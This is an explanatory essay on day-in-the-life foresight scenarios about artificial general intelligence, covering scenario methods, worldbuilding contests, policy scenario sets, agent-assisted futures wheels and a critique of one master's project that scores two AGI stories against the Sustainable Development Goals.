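# Day-in-the-life scenarios about artificial general intelligence, and how they are judged for realism, narrative quality and alignment with the Sustainable Development Goals

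## What is a day-in-the-life scenario, and why write one about AGI?

A day-in-the-life scenario is a short story that follows an invented person through one ordinary day in an imagined future. It belongs to foresight, the organised study of possible futures to inform present decisions. Governments, companies and researchers write such stories to think about technologies whose effects they cannot yet observe. Some writers have recently used the form for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly AI that matches people across most mental tasks. In these stories, the character encounters the technology in everyday settings such as the kitchen, the bus, work or a public meeting.

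### Scenarios and forecasts

A scenario is an account of one way the future could go, written to explore that future rather than predict it. A forecast is a claim about what will happen, often with a date and a probability. In an invented example, a forecaster might put a 60 percent chance on most fifteen-year-olds in Toronto having an AI tutor by the end of 2030. A scenario writer might instead describe a Tuesday in 2030 on which Samira, who is fifteen, is two years ahead in mathematics thanks to her AI tutor. Her teacher now sees each pupil alone for twenty minutes a week, and has just noticed that Samira no longer asks her classmates for anything. Anyone with the school figures could check the forecast in January 2031, but the story can't usefully be checked that way. It succeeds if someone who runs a school reads it and starts to wonder what those twenty minutes with the teacher are for.

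Practitioners use the word "scenario" more loosely than this. *The current state of scenario development* (Bishop, Hines and Collins, 2007) counted more than two dozen definitions in the literature and settled on a broad one, in which a scenario describes a possible future state, how that state might come about, or both. The paper also included forecasting methods in its catalogue of techniques because people in the field already called the results scenarios.

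Spaniol and Rowland (2019), in *Defining scenario*, thought their colleagues had exaggerated the confusion over what a scenario is. They searched the scholarly literature for the phrases "a scenario is" and "scenarios are", found 405 passages, kept the 77 that defined the word, and counted the terms in them. "Future" came up 85 times, "possible" 26, "plausible" 19 and "story" 18. They used the counts to assemble a composite definition, in which a scenario is about the future and deals with outside forces that its users do not control. It is possible and plausible (it could happen, which is weaker than being probable), takes the form of a narrative, and belongs to a set of meaningfully different alternatives. A word count cannot show that everyone who writes "plausible" means the same thing by it, and most of the passages came from one school of scenario planning. Still, if a scenario must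 belong to a set, one day in one future does not meet the definition unless it is paired with a contrasting day.

### What kind of scenario a single day is

Bishop and colleagues also describe a typology by the Swedish researcher Börjeson and her co-authors, which sorts scenarios by the question they answer. Predictive scenarios answer "what will happen?" and are effectively forecasts. Exploratory scenarios, such as Samira's Tuesday, answer "what can happen?" Normative scenarios start with a target and describe how to reach it, though many writers use the term more broadly for any future that somebody wants or fears. If a school board decided that every pupil should have an hour a week alone with a teacher, and then asked for a story in which AI tutors make that affordable, the story would be normative.

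This distinction is hard to maintain in practice. A cheerful story makes its world look desirable, whether or not the writer intended that, and a writer covering one day has to leave out nearly everything. *Scenarios in Computing Research* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2025) quotes the scholar Selin, who describes scenarios as "always selective and political".

Scenarios also differ in how they handle time. A writer could tell the tutoring story as a sequence in which the ministry buys licences in 2027, teachers strike over staffing in 2028, and a 2029 settlement creates the twenty-minute meetings. Bishop and colleagues call this a chain scenario or future history. The alternative is a snapshot of the world at one moment, which they call an end-state scenario or "day in the life". Samira's Tuesday is a snapshot, so the reader would have to guess whether the strike is why her teacher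 looks tired.

### A short history of the form

Scenario planning began in the 1950s, when Herman Kahn, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the American military, wrote out sequences of events by which a nuclear war might start and unfold. According to Spaniol and Rowland, the humorist Leo Rosten suggested the name "scenario", a word Hollywood had dropped in favour of "screenplay", and Kahn liked it because it emphasised creating a story more than forecasting. In 1967 Kahn and Anthony Wiener described scenarios as hypothetical sequences of events, a description that doesn't easily fit an account of a day when little happens.

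Pierre Wack brought the method into business at Royal Dutch Shell in the 1970s. The version that later consultants popularised crosses two large uncertainties to produce four futures. Bishop and colleagues regret that most practitioners know no other version. They also found that most published methods concentrate on the logic behind the stories and contain very little about writing them.

An advisory group to the European Commission wanted to know what living with "ambient intelligence" might be like for ordinary people in 2010. The term meant computing built into clothes, cars and furniture that would recognise the people nearby and respond to them. *Scenarios for Ambient Intelligence in 2010* (Ducatel, Bogdanowicz and colleagues, 2001), compiled with the help of 35 experts, opens with four stories about such a life. Maria, on a business trip, walks through immigration without stopping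 while a device on her wrist handles the identity checks. Dimitrios takes a coffee break while a digital double answers his calls in his own voice. Carmen shares a stranger's car to work and orders her shopping through the fridge. Annette and Solomon attend an environmental studies group in a room that schedules their learning and talks to them. Only Carmen's story runs from waking to coming home, but all four cover events on the scale of a single day.

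Ducatel and colleagues called these scenarios plausible futures, not predictions. The scenarios were hardly neutral, since the Commission wanted a focus for its next research programme, and the preface, signed by executives at Finmeccanica and Philips, describes scenario planning as a tool to help "invent our future". Other researchers responded with stories in which the same technology goes wrong. For *Dark scenarios* (2010), they checked each plot against the available technology and press reports of similar events. According to a passage quoted in *AmI Innovation Narrative*, by 2010 researchers were often still building from scratch the systems that the original four scenarios required.

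Designers and computer scientists have since developed similar forms. In science fiction prototyping, a writer tries out a technology in a short piece of fiction before anyone builds it. In design fiction, a designer makes an object from the imagined world, such as a product catalogue or a user manual, and leaves the audience to infer the rest. Speculative design is the wider practice of designing things to provoke argument about the future. Barnett and colleagues searched a decade of computing research and found 59 papers that used scenarios to explore emerging technologies. About two papers a year appeared between 2015 and 2020, compared with fifteen in 2024, and 21 of the 59 dealt mainly with AI. The most common label was speculative design. They warn that researchers who know the method by one name can miss what others have learned under another.

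### What one person's day adds to a table of trends

A character in a scenario has to live with all the changes at once, so the writer has to work out how they affect one another. Advocates of scenarios emphasize this advantage. A planner in 2001 could have listed road pricing, software agents and corporate travel separately in a table, but Maria's story connects them. Her company's purchasing power gets her cheap priority access to a city centre that most drivers cannot enter. This privilege for rich foreigners causes a row, and the government has to give toll revenue to public transport to calm it.

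Writing a scene also forces decisions that a trend line lets everyone postpone. When Dimitrios's wife calls, his digital double imitates his voice and tries to put her off, then judges from her replies that the call is urgent enough to disturb him. "Automated call handling" sounds harmless as a row in a table, but to write the scene, the writer has to assume that a wife will put up with this, and a reader can object. The assumption goes unquestioned in the story, which moves on to the child's homework. The experts who worked on the scenarios did address control in their analysis, where they asked that ordinary people always have an off-switch within reach. The scene therefore makes the assumption visible to readers who look for it, which is a more modest benefit than advocates tend to claim.

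The benefit researchers mention most often is that people without technical training can respond to a story and write one. *My Future with My Chatbot* (2024) asked participants for 300 words of fiction about personal chatbots five years in the future, and told them only that a scenario needs a setting, characters with motives, and a plot that leads to some impact. *Make It Sound Like a Lawyer Wrote It* (2026) gave participants nearly the same instructions for scenarios about generative AI in legal disputes. Barnett and colleagues quote a participant in another study who was delighted to have something specific to show clients, who hated how abstract other AI ethics tools were.

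That is testimony from people who had just enjoyed the exercise. The practice also falls well short of the ideal. In the largest group of papers in the review, 21 of the 59, participants only ranked options or gave feedback, and in 19 of those, experts alone had written the scenarios. Barnett and colleagues also cite a complaint by Harrington and Dillahunt that popular design fictions revolve around the needs of affluent white people in rich countries. A story about one person's day is especially open to this problem, because the choice of person determines whose troubles it covers. Maria, for example, is a businesswoman with a hotel reservation, and nobody wrote a scenario about a commuter stuck outside the toll ring.

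A more basic objection, which applies even to a well-chosen character, is that a snapshot doesn't show how the world got there. Samira's teacher might have her twenty-minute meetings because the union won them in a strike, or because half the staff left and nobody replaced them. Her Tuesday would be the same either way, but a school board reading the story has to act in the years before it. The board should expect a fight in the first case and think about recruitment in the second.

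The usual reply is that a timeline can accompany the snapshot, and this partly worked in the 2001 project. Ducatel and colleagues used the script of each story to work out which developments in technology, markets and society would have to come first. They judged that Maria's world could arrive fairly early, because it mostly extended existing systems, and that Carmen's was further off. They drew up technology timelines and derived five requirements from them, including unobtrusive hardware and a seamless network. But the timelines are in the analysis and annexes, so readers may remember the stories without ever having read the timelines. A writer can also include some history in the story itself, as the two-sentence aside about Maria's toll does.

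### AGI and the Sustainable Development Goals

Writing such a story about AGI is harder because people define the term differently. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, trace it to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who used it for systems that rival the human brain and can be used wherever a task would otherwise need human intelligence. Shane Legg coined the term independently in 2001. OpenAI's 2018 charter, quoted in Infobae's *¿La IA ya es de nivel humano?* (2026), defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) defines it as matching the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Burnell and colleagues propose testing a system on ten faculties, from perception to social cognition, and comparing its results with those of a representative sample of adults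 who have at least a secondary education.

Whether AGI already exists depends on which of these definitions one uses. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said that people might look back on the model as the moment AGI was created. Astra had just set the record on the ARC-AGI-3 test, but the foundation behind the test replied that it was not claiming the model was AGI (Live Science, *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*). *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) adds that Brockman gave no definition of AGI and that no generally accepted test for it exists. Musser points out in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that AGI arrived several years ago by some older definitions.

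A story therefore has to specify which kind of AGI it assumes, because that determines much of the plot. Infobae distinguishes an AI that does well-specified tasks under human supervision from one that can be left to work alone. Samira's teacher would keep her job if the AI tutor needed supervision, but might lose it if the tutor could teach thirty children alone. If the story says only "AGI", two readers can imagine these two different schools and disagree about whether the story is believable.

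Modarresi Tehrani (2025) chose scenarios over prototypes for *What would be the impact of AGI on society*, a master's project at OCAD University in Toronto, reasoning that nobody had yet achieved AGI. That premise is now disputed, but scenarios would be worth writing even if AGI existed. Its arrival would not settle how families, employers and city councils adapt to it, and a day-in-the-life scenario can show how they might.

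The project based its idea of a good society on the Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs), seventeen goals with 169 targets that the member states of the United Nations adopted in 2015 and aimed to achieve by 2030. Modarresi Tehrani concentrated on five of them: health, education, clean energy, decent work and climate action. The goals give writers a checklist they didn't draw up themselves, so they have to consider what has happened to schools, wages and the power supply, which they might leave out of a story about an automated kitchen.

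Modarresi Tehrani wrote two contrasting days for a character called Dana and scored both on realism, narrative quality and alignment with the Sustainable Development Goals.

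## How are these stories written?

Writers usually build a world first and put a person in it near the end. They pick a question and a date, list the forces that could change the answer, and rank them by impact and by uncertainty. They then take the two forces that rank highest on both, imagine two outcomes for each, and combine these into four possible worlds. Finally, they choose a person to live in one of those worlds and work through that person's day.

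### From two uncertainties to a paragraph

A city's public library might start a scenario by asking what its branch staff should be doing in 2036. This is a better question to start from than "How will AGI change society?" because someone at the library can act on the answer. The date is far enough away for the work to have changed, but many of the current staff will still be there.

The list of forces can be long and might include how much an AI can do with nobody checking it, what an hour of it costs, how many old people live alone, the library's budget, copyright law, and how far people trust an answer from a machine. The writer then scores each force on how much it would change the staff's work and how hard it is to predict. The number of old people living alone matters to a library, but demographers can estimate it fairly well, so it goes into all four worlds as background. Copyright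 law is hard to predict but would change little at the desk, so the writer drops it. The two forces that score high on both are whether AI can finish a whole job unsupervised and whether an ordinary household can afford an AI that good.

| | Households can afford it | Households can't afford it |
|---|---|---|
| **AI needs supervision** | People do their paperwork at home and bring in whatever the AI got wrong. | Librarians sit beside people at the library's terminals and check the results. |
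| **AI works alone** | Few people come in with questions. Those who do come want company or a warm room. | The library has a few terminals and must decide who gets them. |

The two forces must be able to vary independently. Someone who thinks competition always drives down the price of capable AI will not believe in the bottom-right world, and would need a different pair. The table's bottom row also gives a rough definition of AGI for the story, as an AI that can do any desk job from start to finish as a competent adult would.

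The writer next chooses a character, and the bottom right-hand world offers several. A resident rich enough to have AGI at home would hardly notice the library, and somebody who needs a terminal would see only their own appointment, but the librarian who runs the queue would see everyone's. Earth4All, which invited young people to write about a future character for a 2026 competition, suggests asking what the character's daily life looks like, what has changed for the better, and what challenges came up along the way. The question about improvements is useful even in a gloomy world because it keeps the writer from making everything worse.

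The writer can now draw up a timetable and ask of each hour what the two uncertainties have changed. Often the answer should be nothing. The librarian still eats a sandwich at her desk, and a day with a marvel in every hour reads like a catalogue. Coons has drawn up a checklist for the prose itself, but the first hour might come out like this:

> By ten past nine Joan has booked every slot until Friday. Mr Pires has the first one, forty minutes, and he spends six of them telling the terminal about his late wife. Joan doesn't hurry him. Once he has explained himself, he can go home, and the AI will write his pension appeal, file it and argue with the ministry for as long as that takes. He finishes with eight minutes to spare. A boy with no booking asks for them because he wants to know whether to leave school. In the spring Joan would have said yes, but the council counts overruns now, and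 the Eastgate branch lost a terminal over them.

Most of this follows from the table. Nobody sits with Mr Pires because the AI needs no supervision, and he has only forty minutes because he can't afford one at home. The rule about overruns, however, wasn't on the list of forces, and is there to give Joan a reason to hesitate. The rule is useful, since a library could decide today how it would ration time with an AI. But it rests on no evidence, and a reader can't tell it apart from the details that follow from the analysis.

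The ranking is also less reliable than the table makes it look, because the marks are guesses by the people who happened to be present. A force ranked third is either left out of all four worlds or kept the same in each, even though it could change the story. If trust in AI collapsed in 2033, for example, Joan would have no queue.

### The 2022 worldbuilding contest

The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that works on extreme risks from technology, gave all entrants to its 2022 *Worldbuilding competition* the same world, so they did not have to choose any uncertainties. The year is 2045 and AGI has existed for at least five years. Technology is advancing rapidly, and AI is transforming one sector after another. The United States, the European Union and China have kept a steady, if uneasy, balance of power, while India, Africa and South America are rising fast. The world has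 avoided large wars and other global disasters, it is not a dystopia, and its outlook is hopeful. Entrants had to explain how this world came about and what living there would be like.

Each entry had four parts:

- a timeline from 2022 to 2045, with at least two events and one figure (a change in GDP, say) for every year;
- two "day in the life" stories of 750 to 1,000 words, each about an individual somewhere in the world in 2045;
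- answers to a set of questions, nearly all limited to 250 words;
- one original piece of art, music, video or other non-text media, lasting no more than five minutes.

Entries with incomplete timelines were at a disadvantage, and those whose timelines included fewer than ten years were disqualified. The Future of Life Institute listed fourteen questions in its launch announcement, though entrants mention thirteen in their accounts. The questions covered matters that a short story could easily avoid: how the AGI had remained safe, whether one system was far more powerful than the rest, how the world had escaped an AI arms race, and how long the richest 1 percent and the poorest 20 percent could expect to live. The organisers wanted the parts of an entry to fit together. For example, a story might feature an institution that the answers explained.

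The contest drew 144 teams, made up of 352 people from 44 countries. The figure of about 150 entries that sometimes appears comes from *Here are the finalists from FLI’s $100K Worldbuilding Contest* by Wagner, himself a finalist. First prize was $20,000, but prizes grew with team size, and a winning team of five would share twice that. Namgyal and Hanschke, two doctoral students on the five-person team that came third, describe weekly meetings to collect ideas, with small tasks in between. One task was for each member to write a day in their own life in 2045. The team did this while still designing the world, although the textbook order is to design the world first. They then spent a weekend polishing the parts and making them consistent.

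#### What "plausible" and "aspirational" meant

The organisers of the Future of Life Institute's Worldbuilding Contest asked for worlds that were plausible and aspirational. In the podcast interview *Anthony Aguirre and Anna Yelizarova on FLI’s Worldbuilding Contest* (2022), Aguirre said a world should be internally consistent, obey the laws of physics and have technology plausible for 2045, but it did not have to be the most likely future. An aspirational world was one that "we would like to inhabit", and he wanted entrants to imagine it without irony or apology.

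The part about technology is circular, and the other definition doesn't make clear who "we" includes. Namgyal and Hanschke's team spent a good deal of time considering whom the future would be hopeful for before they imagined any world.

The judges first chose twenty finalists. The public then had a month to comment, and the judges considered those comments when ranking the finalists. According to Namgyal and Hanschke, people gave feedback on whether the worlds inspired them and whether they would like to live there. This feedback provides some evidence of how appealing the worlds are, but hardly any of whether they could happen.

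Some readers thought the ground rules were implausible. One commenter on the Future of Life Institute's announcement expected superintelligence within a couple of years of AGI, and so believed that no plausible story could satisfy the rules. An organiser replied that rapid takeoff wasn't guaranteed and that the aim was a world that was interesting, but not too interesting. The contest kept most other things as they are now in order to vary one thing at a time. This is a fair reason to set such rules for an exercise, though it doesn't make them more likely to hold.

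Another commenter made an objection that applies to any story with a required happy ending. The commenter wrote that people asked in January 2020 for optimistic stories about COVID would have described a virus that was less infectious and less deadly than the real one, and masks and vaccines that worked better. A government that planned around those stories would have chosen bad policies, because it couldn't change how infectious the virus was. In the same way, people writing about AGI would assume that alignment (getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend) turned out to be easy. The commenter proposed that entrants start from realistic conditions and then show people steering towards a good result, however hard that might be. An organiser agreed that good outcomes due to luck were less useful, and offered to consider changing the rules.

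Entrants' comments suggest the worry was justified. Wagner admitted in the same discussion that his story made new institutions such as prediction markets look effortless to adopt, though he thought their adoption was unlikely. He also found many of the other stories surprisingly gloomy about corporations and the climate but not about alignment, and some entrants didn't seem to know that alignment was hard. On a later podcast from the Future of Life Institute, one entrant called it "extremely contrived" that people in the story handled such fast-moving AGI well enough to survive. So a writer could meet the contest's standard of plausibility while privately thinking the outcome very unlikely.

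The judges do not seem to have favoured caution either. The first-prize world, Mako Yass's "To Light", features an AI-designed pill that greatly extends life and wipes out most human diseases, according to the Future of Life Institute. Wagner's favourites among the finalists ranged from a sober future history that reminded him of a United Nations report to a world where people build hive minds in orbit around the sun.

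#### Asimov's training day

One entrant, Wood, published both of his stories. *A day in the life of Asimov, 2045* (Wood, 2022) follows a young man through a day of compulsory training with an AI tutor. Everybody over ten must attend 72 days a year. People who stay away or do badly gradually lose privileges: they travel more slowly, spend less time in virtual worlds and eat slightly less tasty food. Asimov doesn't mind the training, because the tutor is brilliant and the exercises are always a surprise. In the morning he does a kind of mathematics that AIs discovered. In the afternoon he has to light a fire with twigs and cook mushrooms and root vegetables, in case the AGI ever stops working. Afterwards he meets his partner Angela, who is 85 and in excellent health thanks to rejuvenation therapy. She tells him that her menopause reversal is complete. She wants a baby and suggests an artificial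 womb, but Asimov isn't sure what to think.

Wood presents this as a happy day, and under the contest's rules the world is not dystopian. A reader could still dislike a machine that makes people's dinners worse until they come to class, and the story is better because it allows that reaction.

His companion story does something similar. Patricia turns 115, plays golf, and goes to a virtual concert where her family has arranged for a replica of her husband, who died in 2003, to wait in the shadows. An AGI agent had been collecting memories of him from everyone who knew him, and had searched Patricia's while she slept. She feels joy, fear and a little disgust. None of the contest's questions was about replicas of the dead. The problem comes up here because Wood needed something to happen on Patricia's birthday.

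The story of Asimov's day doesn't explain how its world came about. Wood explains this in his answers, where rival governments adopt common safety principles because they all fear catastrophe, and separate AIs gradually merge until people simply speak of "the AGI". The answers also describe a worldwide system of AI surveillance that the public at first distrusted. Someone who had read only the story might well judge its world differently after learning about the surveillance.

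#### The 2026 challenge

Existential Hope, a programme of the Foresight Institute in the United States, ran a similar competition with $10,000 in prizes and a deadline of 30 June 2026. The organisers of the earlier contest like the programme enough to have recommended $485,000 to expand it, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Foresight Institute* (2026), a grant notice. Entrants could use AI tools, but first had to take a free course of an hour and a half. Existential Hope's *AI Futures Worldbuilding Course* gives four judging criteria:

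- *Imagination*: whether the world shows the judges something new and stretches what feels possible.
- *Ambition grounded in reality*: whether it aims for something big while staying close enough to the present that somebody could trace a path there.
- *Coherence*: whether technology, society, daily life and conflict fit together reasonably.
- *Hopefulness*: whether the future is worth building towards, and good without feeling naive.

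This is clearer than "plausible and aspirational" because a judge can score coherence and grounding separately. A world can be internally consistent and still be unreachable from the present. Hopefulness still mixes two judgements, since a future can be very good while the account of it is naive.

The course also answers part of the COVID objection. Existential Hope's *Worldbuilding Course Worksheet* starts from a 2035 in which AI is powerful but still a tool under human direction. Automation has badly disrupted office work, the benefits are uneven, and many people are being left behind. Participants describe the world they want and then work backwards through 2033 and 2030, a technique that planners call backcasting. They must also say which part of their plan is too idealistic and what could block it. Daily life is one of several items they must keep consistent with each other, but they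 don't have to create a character or follow one through a day.

### Writing about a world instead of a person

Policy researchers usually leave the character out as well. *The future of AI*, published in July 2025 by the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, has five scenarios with two endings each. In *Plateau*, AI runs into technical limits, and in *Big AI*, a few companies come to dominate. The others are *Diplomacy*, *Arms Race* and *Takeoff*.

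The Centre for Future Generations thought two uncertainties were too few, so it used morphological analysis, which means choosing a set of parameters and combining their possible values. It began with 25 parameters and kept nine that were as independent of one another as possible. One was whether AI agents can speed up AI research at least threefold. Another was whether at least twenty countries or regions, including the US, the EU and China, have signed a binding agreement to restrict the most powerful models. Each parameter was either true or false, which gives 2⁹, or 512, combinations.

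To narrow down the combinations, the team looked for pairs and triplets of values that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy. For example, they ruled out an AI arms race between the United States and China unless AI could already speed up AI research. That removed 128 (2⁷) combinations, a quarter of the total, because it fixed two of the nine values and left seven free. The researchers grouped the remaining combinations into ten storylines and revised them with feedback from twenty experts. They declined to say how likely any storyline was.

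The method makes more assumptions explicit than a two-by-two table does, so a critic can check each one. One rule, for instance, excludes any world without a treaty in which some developer is at least a year ahead of all competitors while the leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one. These conditions contradict each other if the front-runner is American, but a Chinese front-runner would meet both as the centre words them, so the rule excludes that world too. The team also left out worlds where powerful open models exist and nobody misuses them on a large scale. It considered these worlds less relevant to policy, not unlikely, but a reader who sees only the finished scenarios could easily assume they were judged unlikely.

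The centre then arranges the results for readers by whether progress is fast or gradual and whether one actor or many control it.

A story about a world, unlike the one about Joan's morning at the library, lets the reader see the order of events and learn from it. In one ending of *Plateau*, a company releases a powerful open model with safeguards against misuse. A research collective breaks the safeguards in December 2027, and uncensored versions spread online. Ransomware then hits shops and local governments, and by mid-2028 other AI companies are selling expensive protection to small firms. A minister reading this can see that a law would have had to come before the release, because nobody can recall a model once it is on the internet.

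The drawback is visible in the same passage, where older adults "find themselves increasingly alienated" and the story moves on. A day-in-the-life writer would have to choose one older adult and decide what she can no longer do on a particular day and whether anyone helps her. The Centre for Future Generations acknowledges leaving out most day-to-day disruption to keep the scenarios manageable.

Aguirre illustrates what such detail adds with a self-driving car. If a character gets into one after a night of drinking, the writer has to decide who owns the car and whether it is spying on her. He also told the Future of Life Institute's podcast about a 2019 summit where forty or fifty people wrote stories and played roles in an imagined future. They came up with the idea of AI assistants that have a legal duty to act in their user's interest, as a doctor or lawyer does, and it led to two published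 papers. This is weak evidence for the method, because it is a single success recalled by an organiser, but the idea would be hard to reach from 512 combinations of true and false.

### Letting AI agents work out the consequences

However writers build a world, they have to work out the consequences of each development, and people are not very good at this over long periods. *Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks* (Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could help, using a brainstorming method called the futures wheel. Participants write a development in the middle of a page and ask what happens next, then repeat the question for each answer, usually for three rounds. For Joan's library, they might suggest in the first round that people queue before dawn for a terminal. In the second, they might suggest that some of those people sell their places,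 and in the third that the council demands identity papers, which keeps undocumented residents away.

The researchers chose four AI products at different stages of development: a companion chatbot, a soft toy that answers children's science questions, a "griefbot" that imitates a dead relative, and a concept for an app that would match people seeking assisted dying with providers. Six agents worked through each wheel separately. They all ran on the same language model, GPT-4.1 mini, but each was given a different attitude: alarmed, skeptical, overwhelmed, curious, cautiously optimistic or enthusiastic. In a pilot without these attitudes, over 90 percent of the final consequences were risks. After finishing a wheel, each agent sorted its results into risks and benefits, and another model removed duplicates.

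The team ran the process thirty times per product. This produced 86 to 110 consequences for each product, which were reduced to 27 to 47 distinct risks. For comparison, 42 experts and 42 laypeople filled in their own futures wheels, some with AI suggestions available, and identified 13 to 33 risks per product. Of another 290 experts, 170 rated risks the agents had identified and 120 rated risks people had identified.

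The agents more often named systemic risks, which could spread widely through society. In one set of human answers, only 24 percent of the risks were systemic. But raters thought the experts' risks were more likely, and laypeople raised concerns with more emotional force. It makes sense that far-reaching risks seem less likely, because they depend on a chain of events. If each of three steps has an even chance of following from the one before, the whole chain has one chance in eight. A writer who takes a detail from the outer ring of the wheel should keep this in mind.

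The agents also missed some risks. Seven senior specialists who reviewed 85 of the risks they generated added 19 new ones. All three models that the team tried at the generation stage produced mostly social consequences and almost no environmental ones. That omission would be a serious fault in a story meant to cover clean energy and climate action.

Fröhling and colleagues therefore propose that agents first supply a broad list, and that people then judge it and add context and experience from their own lives. The proposal was meant for risk assessment, but it would suit fiction fairly well. The agents could suggest that a city might ration AGI by the hour, while somebody who has waited in a benefits office would have a better idea of what Mr Pires does with his first six minutes. Other researchers have gone further and had language models write whole stories, including some about healthcare.

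## How did one project score its own stories about AGI?

Modarresi Tehrani started from what people fear about AGI, used those fears to look for relevant SDGs, chose five, and rated how likely the world was to achieve each. The two stories about Dana came next, developed without a table of uncertainties, and their scores fill about a page after them. Modarresi Tehrani submitted the work in April 2025 for a master's degree in strategic foresight and innovation. It is desk research by one student, but it shows enough of its steps for a reader to check them.

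### Choosing five goals

Modarresi Tehrani sorted the fears using causal layered analysis, a foresight method that describes an issue at four depths. The top layer, the litany, holds headlines and everyday complaints, which for AGI included the headline "AGI to replace 40% of jobs by 2040". The second layer holds systemic causes such as laws and economic pressures, and here they included automation without retraining and regulators who can't keep up. The third layer, the worldview, holds the values people bring to the subject. For AGI, this layer included a belief that humans are exceptional and shouldn't hand their decisions to machines, and a distrust left over from social media. The deepest layer is a metaphor for the whole issue, in this case a ship in uncharted waters whose broken compass stood for people's fading trust in institutions.

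It isn't clear whose fears these are. Modarresi Tehrani writes that the analysis draws on original survey data and describes how respondents felt, but the methods chapter rules out human subjects and primary data collection. Modarresi Tehrani also gives no sample size or list of questions. Readers therefore can't treat these fears as survey results, though a survey might well have found the same ones.

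Modarresi Tehrani then went through the four layers again and attached SDGs to each, which produced ten goals. The cut from ten to five is harder to follow because Modarresi Tehrani gives different reasons in different chapters. One is that the five fit the "water-energy-food nexus", the idea that supplies of all three depend on one another, yet the goals for water and hunger are not among the five. Modarresi Tehrani also writes that only goals with significant progress stayed in, but later describes the five as places where AGI meets critical gaps. A goal can have both progress and gaps, but then most of the seventeen would qualify. For the last step, Modarresi Tehrani relied on a graph in which five goals had the biggest dots, without explaining what determined the dots' size. Two further reasons, the amount of published evidence and the overlap in stakeholders, are sensible, but Modarresi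 Tehrani doesn't show how the rejected goals compared.

The layered analysis supports a different list of goals. Goal 16, on peace, justice and strong institutions, comes up in three of the four layers, including the compass, but the project dropped it and kept health and clean energy, which come up in only one layer each. The omission matters because in both stories an AGI runs the city and residents vote on its proposals, yet none of the five chosen goals is about how a city should make decisions.

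Modarresi Tehrani also argues that the first story validates the choice of goals because all five appear in it naturally. But a writer who sets out to include five goals can usually do so, and could have done the same with five others.

### Rating the goals

Modarresi Tehrani then rated each goal out of ten for "likelihood of implementation", based on popularity, activity and freshness. The scoring was modelled on Trend Hunter, a website where more than 100,000 contributors post trends and staff look for patterns in them, according to its *About Trend Reports*. Modarresi Tehrani had no such contributors and relied on desk research, Trend Hunter itself and AI tools.

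Climate action scored highest, at 8.5. Health and education got 7.5 each, clean energy 7.0, and decent work 5.5. Climate action did well because of heavy media attention, policy commitments and new ideas such as carbon capture. Decent work also got plenty of attention, mostly from people afraid of losing their jobs, but Modarresi Tehrani found too little policy to support it. The text doesn't explain how the three factors were combined into one score.

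Popularity and freshness measure how much people talk about a goal and how many new ideas it attracts. That is a reasonable way to spot a consumer trend, but a goal can have both and still fail. A few pages after the 8.5 score, Modarresi Tehrani reports that climate action remains insufficient and that only six countries had submitted their new targets by the deadline. Official statistics offer little check either. The United Nations' *The Sustainable Development Goals Report 2026* lists climate action among the areas where fewer than a third of the indicators have enough data to show a trend.

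A second set of ratings covers how far AGI could speed up each goal. Education is rated highest at 9.0, because of AI tutors, and decent work is again lowest at 6.5. The two sets measure different things, and neither counts toward the stories' scores.

### Which AGI?

Modarresi Tehrani credits researchers at Google DeepMind with a seven-level scale of AI that ends in superintelligence and "quantum-powered AI". Their paper, *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), instead sets out six levels, numbered 0 to 5, based on how well a system performs and over how wide a range of tasks. A system at level 2, "competent AGI", does at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. Quantum computing would be out of place on this scale, because it rates systems by what they can do, regardless of how they work.

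They don't require an AGI to do physical tasks, either. Much of what Dana enjoys in the first story, such as drones, floating parks and a waterfall on a skyscraper, would need factories and builders as well as intelligence. Neither story makes clear how capable its AGI is.

Some of the figures the project gives for AGI are about AI in general. Modarresi Tehrani writes that AGI could help with 79 percent of SDG targets and harm 35 percent. These percentages match those in *The role of artificial intelligence in achieving the Sustainable Development Goals* (Vinuesa, Azizpour and colleagues, 2020), which counted as AI any software with at least one ability from a list that included recognising faces and forecasting the weather. Modarresi Tehrani also cites the UN's finding that 17 percent of SDG targets were on track, but attributes it to the UN's 2023 report and in one place changes it to 17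 percent of countries being on track with climate goals. The UN reported the finding in 2024, according to Xinhua's *Only 17% of SDGs on track* (2024).

Oddly, some of the sources in the recommendations are about organizations called AGI rather than artificial general intelligence. Ag Growth International's *AGI Sustainability Roadmap* (2020) is a brochure from a maker of grain bins and other farm equipment. Its chief executive writes that "AGI plays a massive role in the world's sustainability narrative", which would make the brochure look relevant to anyone searching for AGI and sustainability together. The American Geosciences Institute also goes by AGI, and its *Geoscience for Sustainability* describes the institute's work to bring the SDGs into science teaching.

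The recommendations name Ag Growth's grain storage and spell out the institute's full name, so Modarresi Tehrani knew what these organisations were. But the recommendations also cite the same documents to support claims about artificial intelligence. The claim that AGI optimises smart grids and cuts costs for renewable energy firms links to the roadmap and to another page on Ag Growth's website. The roadmap covers grain spoilage, worker safety and idling trucks, but not smart grids. The recommendations come after the stories and don't affect them directly. The stories cite no sources, so a reader can't trace any detail of Dana's day back to evidence.

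### Dana's two days

In the "Transformative AGI Era", Dana wakes at 6:30 to a simulated sunrise. Her AI assistant, Luna, tells her that her sleep was 92 percent efficient and that it has added vitamin C to her smoothie because an illness is going around. Dana learns from the news that carbon scrubbers have made the air in Paris cleaner than it has been since the 1800s. Vents scent the street with pine, and her driverless bus takes a detour past the waterfall because she wants to see it. At work she sits in a pod shaped like a seashell and debates a puzzle in AGI ethics with colleagues in Tokyo and Buenos Aires.

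Over lunch, Dana checks in on her nephew Liam. His dyslexia score has improved by 30 percent in a month, and he has composed a piece called "Robot Rain". The city's AGI, Mayor Byte, then offers residents two kinds of floating park, and Dana votes for adventure courses with anti-gravity zones. Her Italian lesson is a virtual heist, and her shouting startles the cat into a vase. At dinner, a dessert that reacts to mood turns spicy when her friend Raj mentions his ex. Luna sets an alarm in case there are auroras at three in the morning.

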